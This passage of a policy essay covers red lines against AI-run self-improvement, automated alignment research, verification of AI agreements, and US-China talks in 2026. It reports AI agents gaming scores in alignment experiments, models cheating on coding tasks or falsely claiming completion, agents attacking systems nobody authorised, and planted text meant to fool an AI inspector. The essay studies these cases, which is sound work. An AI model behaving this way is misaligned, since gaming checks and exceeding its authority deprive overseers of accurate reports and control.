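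Sabotage falls on the state that sprints, so a state can avoid it by holding back, whatever its rival does. This gives the threat of sabotage one advantage over a warning about disaster. It is also a good argument for combining the threat with a description of the shared danger, as long as the description does not present control of a recursion as the prize.

### Telling deterrence from attraction

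Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly drawn a red line at recursion, so nobody has seen how a rival would react to one. If a government did draw it, several signs would help show whether the line was deterring the rival or encouraging it to pursue recursion.

| What to observe | If the line deters | If the line attracts |
|---|---|---|
| Time a lab would need to finish a recursion after removing people | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks while the lab remains below the line |
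| Computing power set aside for AI-run research | Grows no faster than the lab's total | Takes a rising share, especially at protected sites |
| Target dates for automated researchers | Slip, or the targets add human control | Move forward faster than other AI targets |
| Officials' reasons for new spending | Safety, or uses unrelated to recursion | The rival's threat proves that recursion is decisive |

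Observers would need to compare these signs with the trend before the announcement. AI research was becoming more automated in 2026 without any such line, and companies might bring their target dates forward because their models had improved. Comparing automated research with a field outside the red line, such as robotics, would help separate the effect of the announcement from general progress.

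OpenAI's public target of March 2028 provides a baseline. If OpenAI moved the target to 2027 after China drew a red line, that would prove little on its own. If it also stopped promising human supervision and moved its research chips to hardened sites, the attraction of the line would be a much better explanation. Successful deterrence would be harder to recognise, because a company that gave up a recursion under threat might say only that its plans had changed.

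The most direct evidence would be officials' advice to their leaders. If a memo urged a government to fund automated research because its rival feared such research, that would support the finish-line worry. Advice to use slower methods to avoid sabotage would be evidence against it. Outsiders are unlikely to see either kind of memo in time to change the policy.

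## The conflict with plans to automate safety research

The companies closest to a red line at recursion say they need automated research to make AI safe. They hope AI systems will do much of the alignment research, which aims to make more advanced AI act as people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement itself. A strict ban on autonomous research fleets would stop alignment research by those fleets along with their other AI research, because it would apply whatever they were studying.

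### Why developers want AI to do the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI can speed up capabilities research and another in which it can speed up safety research. If only the capabilities loop takes off, a few human researchers will have to keep up with large numbers of AIs, and Carlsmith thinks they would probably run out of time.

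Suppose that human researchers would need 20 years to make a superintelligence safe, and that automated capability research would produce one in two years. Safety research would have to go ten times as fast to finish in time. If AI did 80 per cent of the safety work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would still take four years, and someone would have to delay the superintelligence by two years. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to both automate safety research and restrain capabilities.

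OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out an early version of the plan. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence. To check its work, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AIs and search automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

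OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and Sutskever and Leike left the same month. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never received anything close to its promised share of computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

OpenAI still sees automation as a way to do safety research. In September 2026 it wrote that the automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 could also work on safety and alignment. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls building this researcher and using it on the alignment problem by far the most urgent of the company's three main aims. Anthropic says that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

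### What the experiments found

Leike later co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues described earlier. In it, AI agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, while people closed 23 per cent. For example, if the weak supervisor were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model 80 per cent, the people's best method would be right 64.6 per cent of the time and the agents' 79.4 per cent.

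The nine agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and took five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method that worked on mathematics failed on code. At full scale on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading methods gained only half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct ones. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) summed up the study as automated research beating humans. That is true of this task, but the researchers still had to check whether the agents had cheated.

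In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and concealing uncertainty. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

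The best method for each problem improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents were not optimising for. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance.

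The most important result for a red line came from a smaller test. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The model trained on the best set scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An AI largely took over one stage in the training of a stronger AI, although people chose the goal, built the audit and limited Sonnet 5 to producing data.

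None of these experiments would cross Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, since people set the problems and the scoring. The next stage of the plan would conflict with it, because AI would choose the problems as well.

### One fleet with two uses

A lab might assign 10,000 AI researchers to find training methods that make models more honest. Honesty is a central aim of alignment research, because people cannot oversee a system that lies about what it has done. It is also a weakness of current models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples.

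Suppose the lab's AI researchers report 50 promising results a week, of which 20 are real and 30 are false. The lab tests each one with an expensive follow-up run, so it needs 2.5 runs per real discovery. The fleet then finds a method that cuts the false reports from 30 to 5, and the lab needs only 1.25 runs per discovery. If follow-up runs are what limits its research, the lab can now make discoveries twice as fast, even though nobody set out to improve capabilities and the models may be no cleverer than before.

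This example is hypothetical, and the study by Chen and colleagues does not show such a gain. Their check only ruled out large losses of ability, and the models' scores for following instructions fell somewhat in all ten main runs. But earlier alignment work had this double effect. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with overall AI progress. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models better behaved and was key to turning them into useful assistants.

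The overlap may grow as research becomes more automated. Carlsmith points out that many fields, including capability research, are harder to automate because AI's work is difficult to judge. A method that lets people check an AI's alignment research could therefore help a company automate everything else.

A rival would see little difference between a fleet of AI systems studying honesty and one building a more powerful successor, because both would use the same models, chips and engineers. Even a spy who read the lab's records could correctly learn that the project was about honesty and still not know whether it would double the speed of the lab's research. The rival also has reason to worry about a fleet that works only on safety, because the lab could reassign it at any time.

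### Whether to automate, forbid or limit it

Carlsmith argues for pushing as hard as possible to automate alignment research. The goal is an AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI first and have its help. Carlsmith would start with experiments, which people are fairly good at judging, and use the results to find ways of checking more philosophical work. People could keep control by watching the research and stepping in only when they saw a problem, though a rival might find this hard to tell from full autonomy.

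The case for forbidding automated safety research is that people could not trust the results. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain how it could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if the AIs were not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge what those tests prove. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

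A flaw shared by all of a lab's tests can matter far more than the number of tests. Suppose a lab uses five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats every test, all five will miss it about once in 20. A lab that overlooked the shared flaw would underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of more than 150.

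This is a strong argument against letting AI judge whether its successors are safe, but a weaker one for a ban, because human researchers also share assumptions and make unnoticed mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need to train AI to do this kind of work reliably, which takes research. Chen and colleagues add that problems with an objective test are comparatively safe to automate.

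The choice between these views depends largely on whether a ban on automated capability research would hold. If both powers obeyed a red line at recursion, capabilities would advance more slowly and human safety researchers would have more time, so there would be less need to automate their work. If the line failed, a state that had given up automated safety research would face much more powerful AI with only human researchers to make it safe.

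A middle position is to allow the research under limits. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect AI agents that start unauthorised training runs. They also recommend that developers quickly tell their own governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and prevent people and AIs from stealing their software. These limits address the risk of losing control, but would do little to reassure a rival that feared domination, because the warnings would go only to the developer's own government.

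Pachocki wants to combine automated alignment research with a coordinated slowdown, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing safety standards for further development. Clark quotes a similar joint statement, whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that society may need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

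### Possible exemptions

To keep the red line and still allow safety research, states would need an exemption that a rival could accept. The table applies five possible exemptions to the honesty fleet.

| Exemption | What the fleet could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | All of its research | It could switch to capabilities at once |
| Human approval | Whatever a person had reviewed | Reviewers could not keep up |
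| A share of computing power | Research up to the limit | The limit would grow with the lab |
| No training of successors | Develop methods on small models | Small models may not show the worst problems |
| Joint supervision | Research that both states could watch | Each state could learn from the other |

An exemption by topic is the easiest kind to write, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a way to narrow it. Some safety properties, such as avoiding common misconceptions, improve as models become more capable, while others, such as resisting deliberate attacks, do not. States could exempt only research on the second kind. That would exclude some disguised capability work, but the lab would still have a full set of automated researchers that it could reassign to improving capabilities.

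Human approval would work better if people reviewed results instead of every experiment. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would take one person 20 working weeks to review, but the best method for each of the ten problems would take only five hours. A reviewer who saw only these best methods would have to rely on AI monitors to catch cheating in the rest. They would also have to judge whether a higher score meant a more honest model, a kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people often get wrong.

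OpenAI's broken promise shows a problem with setting a limit as a share of computing power. One source told Kahn that the superalignment team never learned how the company would calculate its 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent every year or 5 per cent a year for four years. Rival governments would have even more reason to argue over the calculation. A percentage would also allow more research as the lab grew. If a lab tripled its computing power every year, 20 per cent of the total after two years would be nearly twice the lab's entire original computing power.

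A fixed limit would be safer, and it could be quite low. Training all 1,601 methods for 30 minutes each would take about 800 hours on one chip, or just over a month. A lab could do a lot of this work with a few hundred chips, far too few to train a new frontier model. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder problems may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so studying them could take many long runs.

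A ban on AI training its successors would target the danger most directly. AI could test ideas on small models, but people would have to train any frontier model. The Claude Sonnet 5 test, as Anthropic ran it, would break this rule, but a small change would make it comply. The best training set had only about 2,400 examples. At one minute each, a person could read them all in a 40-hour week and then use them to train the stronger model. The lab would still benefit from what its AI had learned, but it would have to pause for human review before each new generation.

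The most workable exemption would combine this bar with a fixed limit on computing power. It would allow most of the research that Anthropic has published and leave people in charge of each new frontier model. The rival would still need a way to check the limit and confirm that people had done the training. The lab also could not use AI to directly study the problems of its most powerful systems.

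Two governments could automate safety research in a joint project. If both supervised the same AI systems, neither could secretly use them to dominate the other, and both would know at once if the systems became dangerous. But each would also learn the other's methods and could use them in its own project. Joint supervision would therefore work best if the two sides had already agreed to limit their separate projects.

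### How Superintelligence Strategy expects the standoff to end

Hendrycks and colleagues want the red line to be temporary, and write that the standoff should not become "an indefinite stalemate". They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards openness while AI makes them richer. Rivals would then have more to lose from conflict and might reach détente. After that, they could begin "a slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" that would eventually produce superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

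The authors therefore object to a recursion that one state starts under pressure, but would allow one that several states supervise. This position is easier to reconcile with automated safety research than a permanent ban would be, but it complicates their definition. They say that keeping a recursion safe requires meaningful human inspection, which would slow it greatly. Research that depends on human inspection is not fully autonomous, so a recursion run as they recommend might never cross their own red line.

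They also reject the idea that researchers could solve the control problem before starting the recursion. In their view, controlling a recursion is a "wicked" problem, one that nobody can fully define in advance and that changes with each attempt to solve it. They compare it to steering a large institution that can drift from its purpose. Anthropic has found some evidence for this comparison in tests where teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

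Hendrycks and colleagues propose several layers of protection for a supervised recursion. Developers would shape each model's values, limit its abilities, cut the AIs off from outside networks, and monitor them for deception. These safeguards would have to improve as quickly as the AIs, so the plan depends on automated alignment research, in which AIs help develop the safeguards. If states forbade all such work until the détente, they would enter the supervised recursion with little experience of the method meant to keep it safe.

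The low tolerance for risk may be the hardest condition to meet. The paper cites the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and argues that states should stay near that figure. If a recursion took 20 generations, the chance of losing control in each would have to be below about one in seven million. Showing that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take some 20 million trials without a failure, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of a recursion's later stages.

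If each generation carried a 1 per cent risk, the total risk over 20 generations would be 18 per cent, which is in the double-digit range that the authors want states to avoid. Governments that insisted on Compton's limit would probably never start the recursion. They would have to agree on a higher risk or give up the superintelligence that was meant to end the standoff.

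## Replacing the threat with restraint that can be checked

MAIM's proponents want threats against laboratories to eventually give way to mutual restraint, with each state holding back because it can see the other doing the same. They expect the fear of sabotage to make each government demand openness from its rival and offer some in return. Inspections would follow, then agreed limits on AI research, and finally off-switches that the rivals hold jointly.

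An off-switch for a datacenter would be more useful if the chips ran only while both governments kept renewing their permission, because either could then halt the work. If stopping required both to agree, the government building the AI could refuse. A false alarm would lead to a pause instead of a bombed building. But a government could also use the switch in an ordinary trade dispute, and banks and hospitals that relied on the same chips would lose service. States would therefore want the switch to cover only chips used for research, which requires a way to tell research from other uses.

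### The circularity charge

Abecassis of MIRI doubts that this sequence can start. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state which can threaten sabotage gains "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a recursion it cannot see, and it needs transparency to see one. The state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis compares this to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and adds that any transparency won this way would need the utmost scrutiny.

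The objection is decisive if a state will attack only on proof that its rival is running a recursion. But a state might also attack on suspicion, or because its rival refused to admit inspectors, and a refusal is easy to observe. Even a rival that is not running a recursion would then have reason to fear an attack, and inspections could protect it.

Let a be the yearly chance that an innocent lab suffers sabotage by mistake, b the chance once inspectors have access, L the damage from an attack, and C the value of the secrets that inspectors would learn. An innocent state admits the inspectors if

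(a − b)L > C.

Suppose that a is 4 per cent, b is 1 per cent and L is 100. The state will accept inspections that expose secrets worth less than 3. If the secrets are worth 2, innocent states accept inspections, so a state that refuses looks guilty. If they are worth 5, innocent states refuse too, so a refusal is not evidence of guilt.

A government could respond to the second case by threatening twice as much damage, which would raise the limit from 3 to 6. But it would then do twice as much harm whenever it attacked an innocent lab. Inspections that expose fewer secrets would get the same result without that danger.

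So Abecassis is right about a threat that depends on proof, but inspection can break the circle if it is easy enough. Iran's experience suggests that carrying out the threat is a poor way to break it, since inspectors kept some access there through years of threats and lost most of it after the bombing.

### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no large training run may start without a person's informed approval, and that each lab may use at most 10,000 chips for experiments that AI designs and runs. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. If a country declared a million advanced chips and sales records were accurate to within 5 per cent, as many as 50,000 more could be undeclared, five times the limit for one lab's AI-run experiments. National intelligence agencies would therefore still have to look for undeclared datacenters.

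Inspectors would then need to know what the declared chips were doing. One method is to attach simple power meters to a datacenter's existing equipment and record only enough data to infer the type of work. An operator could disguise its work, though Fist and colleagues expect this to be costly. It could also tamper with the meters, but sealed enclosures could reveal the tampering.

Even a reliable meter could not distinguish AI systems doing research from chatbots serving customers, since both run as inference. Inspectors could partly solve this problem by comparing how much inference a company runs with how much it bills to customers. If customers had paid for 60 per cent of it, the company would have to explain the other 40 per cent.

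The chips could provide more detail. Modern AI chips can already securely report some facts about the code they are running, and Fist and colleagues think manufacturers could greatly improve this ability. Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of a lab's jobs to confirm that its records are true, much as tax authorities audit a few returns to deter cheating.

If inspectors choose samples in proportion to computing power, and a forbidden training run uses a fraction v of the total, the chance that n samples include part of it is

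1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

If a run used 5 per cent of the lab's computing power, 60 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For the same chance of catching forbidden work that used only 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples. Spot checks are therefore better suited to the rule on large training runs than to the limit on small experiments. They also show only whether the lab ran what it said it ran, so they would not catch a false record of who approved a job.

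Checking human approval probably requires someone inside the company. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Such evaluators could ask researchers how they make decisions and find out whether the people who approve training runs ever reject one. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. This is the most relevant form of checking now in use, but the evaluators do not work for a rival government, and Beijing would have little reason to take their word.

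A more speculative method would replace the foreign inspector with an AI that both sides trust. The AI would read a lab's secret records, give both sides only a short answer, such as that the lab had not broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Fist and colleagues warn that the lab could plant text in its records to trick the AI, and they expect new tricks and new defences to keep appearing. They would therefore combine several methods and check whether the results agree.

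A bare verdict would also be hard to dispute. If the AI reported a violation, the accused government could not see why, and the accuser could not show the evidence to anyone else. Such a verdict would be safer as grounds for a visit by human inspectors than as grounds for sabotage.

| What inspectors would check | Method | State in late 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Satellite images, sales records, site visits | Large sites are easy to find | Small or hidden stocks |
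| Training or inference | Power meters, reports from chips | Promising if the operator is honest, unproven if not | Whether inference serves customers or research |
| Accuracy of a lab's records | Re-running a random sample of jobs | Not mature | Who chose the work |
| Human approval | Evaluators inside the company | In use at Anthropic | Anything the company withholds |
| Overall compliance | AI inspector that gives only a verdict | Untested between rival states | The reasons for the verdict |

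Fist and colleagues say that none of these verification technologies is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down datacenters.

### Why AI resists arms control

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and because it is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. A missile submarine, by contrast, is plainly a weapon, so a rival can count submarines without learning much about anything else.

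Automated research is especially hard to check because the permitted and forbidden activities can be the same computation. An inspector who read enough of a lab's records to learn whether a person had chosen an experiment would usually also learn what the experiment was. In the example above, this makes C large, so even innocent states have reason to refuse inspection.

States therefore have to choose between limits that are easy to check and limits that target recursion. Checking a limit on the total number of chips would reveal few secrets, but the limit would restrict customers as well as researchers. A limit on who directs the research wouldn't affect customers, but inspectors would have to see a lab's most valuable information to check it. Better technology could ease this tradeoff. For example, an AI inspector that reliably kept secrets would remove much of the conflict, so the dead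 zone may describe AI less accurately in 2036 than it does in 2026.

### Developing the tools before a deal

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to develop this technology before anyone needs it. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, led jointly by companies and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would pay for research, lend out hardware for testing, and build a datacenter whose work outsiders could verify. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions, which a government can afford far more easily than a university can.

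The most useful part of the plan is a competition to test whether cheating can be detected. Each team would receive a small cluster of chips, run real AI work on it, and make mock agreements with the other teams. One agreement might allow inference but forbid pretraining. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence services would be far more capable opponents, but a verification method that failed against a small team would be useless between superpowers.

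They also say that a rule allowing a lab to use reinforcement learning only to improve alignment may be impossible to verify, even in principle. If they are right, states could not exempt safety research based on its purpose alone.

China could be less willing to trust the results if Americans lead the programme. Fist and colleagues would ideally let other governments take part or observe, but they consider speed more important. Putting speed first is reasonable for technology that American companies will use to check one another, but it could waste time in reaching an agreement with China, because Chinese engineers would have to take apart every American device before their government allowed it into a datacenter. Inviting those engineers to attack the prototypes from the start would be slower at first but would probably bring an agreement sooner.

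A programme that began in early 2027 might have little more than a year before an automated AI researcher exists, since OpenAI's target for one is March 2028. The programme would give governments the means to check a limit on recursion if they later agreed on one, but it would not impose a limit itself.

### MIRI's earlier lines

MIRI's alternative moves the red line to something rivals can already see. Abecassis suggests the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. A state could monitor either one without its rivals' permission, so the threat would not depend on transparency the state had not yet obtained. This is the most direct answer to the circularity charge. Moving the red line would also leave more time to respond, since a lab needs the chips long before it can start a recursion.

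Abecassis accepts that a red line at chip manufacturing would delay some of AI's other benefits. It would also conflict with the recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States make more AI chips at home. And it would not restrict existing chips, which may already be enough for an intelligence recursion, so states would have to limit existing datacenters as well as new factories.

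In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that went further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, track chips, and check how their owners used them. The coalition would also ban research that moved towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not yet exist.

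The draft would forbid recursion outright. One advantage over narrower rules is that inspectors would not have to decide whether a person or an AI had directed a forbidden project, because both would be illegal. But they would have to look for forbidden ideas as well as machines, and a few people with notebooks are much harder to find than a datacenter. Companies would also have to give up research they now consider their main business.

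### A promise not to attack

Mazarr would first have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and Washington would make this official doctrine. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the plan relies mainly on resilience. Each country would make its AI infrastructure and society hard to cripple and keep the ability to retaliate. An attack would then gain so little that neither side would have much reason to break its promise.

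Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". It resembles the nuclear standoff more closely than MAIM does, because it depends on each side's ability to survive a first strike. It also suits the dangers that Mazarr considers most likely, a long series of separate incidents in which people misuse AI or an AI causes harm on its own. Stronger hospitals and better cybersecurity would help with many of these incidents, whatever their cause.

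The plan puts no limit on recursion. Either country could start a recursion, and the other would already have promised to leave it alone. That promise is easy to keep if progress is gradual, because the second country can keep up, but if a recursion brings a sudden change, the promise will be hardest to keep when it matters most. Resilience also offers limited protection from an AI that nobody controls, although Mazarr does include work on alignment and control.

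The promise would be more useful as a reward for accepting inspections. In the earlier example, a credible pledge never to attack an inspected lab would cut b from 1 per cent to zero. An innocent state would then accept inspections that exposed secrets worth up to 4 instead of 3. However, states could not also follow Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure, because inspectors cannot check hidden datacenters.

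### Trade as pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) look for pressure that does not involve sabotage. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

Trade-based pressure is much less likely than a maiming attack to start a war, so the threat is easier to believe. It also avoids the circularity problem, because a government can apply it when its rival refuses to negotiate, without first detecting a recursion.

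The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China would have little to gain by agreeing unless the United States offered some relief in return for compliance. China might also respond to new restrictions by making more of its own chips, which would make later restrictions less effective. Like sanctions against Russia, trade pressure may fail if the target thinks its goal is worth the economic losses.

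Salib and Goldstein's point about second place is a problem for Amodei's September plan, which calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls. In November he added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chinese officials could reasonably read this as an offer for both countries to slow down while the United States stays ahead. They would find it easier to accept a limit that applied equally to both countries' largest training runs than one that froze the current gap.

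### What companies have promised

Salib and Goldstein report that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of frontier AI. Amodei gave two reasons in an essay that month. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. Amodei feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

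Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. He distinguished this "pacing" from a halt, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to improve alignment.

The November essay came closer to a rule about recursion. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei describes "full RSI" as models building their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding, and calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". To prevent it, he suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

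A waiting period would lengthen each round of a recursion. If a lab needs 90 days to build a new model, a 60-day wait extends the round by 67 per cent, to 150 days. If automation cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait makes the round seven times as long, at 70 days. The rule would therefore restrain a fast recursion more than a slow one. It would also stop the time between generations from shrinking towards zero, which Ord identified as a condition for growth without limit by a fixed date.

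The waiting period is also easier to check than a rule about human judgement, since inspectors would mainly need to know when the lab finished the model and when it first used the model for research. One weakness is that the wait applies only to "significantly" better models. If a 5 per cent improvement was too small to trigger the wait, a company could release ten models, each 5 per cent better than the last, and end up with one 63 per cent better than the model it started from.

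More importantly, the rule would slow a recursion without forbidding it. Once the 60 or 90 days were over, a lab could legally let thousands of AIs build the next model without any people, which would cross Hendrycks and Khoja's red line.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

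StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay moved the start from November to January, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would lose 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. A commenter wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The evaluators inside Anthropic could answer that, and a public statement from them would make the delay much more convincing.

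Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and estimated how much each measure would slow progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
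| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because other research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times larger would be only a week or two. The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they apply it to every small improvement, which Amodei's wording would not require.

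Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. Unlike MAIM, this plan would begin with a sacrifice instead of a threat. The pause would set the United States back if China did not respond, and Lifland would then have it resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

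### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started talking without any public threat of sabotage. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the two countries have agreed on how to handle AI vastly better than humans.

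*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would be a useful step towards inspections, because governments that test models the same way can compare results without exchanging the models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds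 Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

At Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Taken literally, Xi's principle would rule out recursion without human involvement, but his appeal did not commit China to a limit. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A company that automated its research would not break that agreement, because designing a new model is not a military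 decision.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires on recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | Nothing, though outsiders might see one begin |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic, once | Nothing |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | A pause before each new frontier model joins capabilities research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody yet | A longer pause, if it became law |
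| US-China dialogue | Both governments | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Nothing, unless they agree that a recursion counts as an incident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Both governments, by Bessent's account | Nothing |

Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments could start modestly by agreeing that the incident channel covers any large training run that begins without a person's approval. Each would have to find out whether such runs were happening in its own country, which neither can reliably do today, but neither would have to admit inspectors or slow its companies down.
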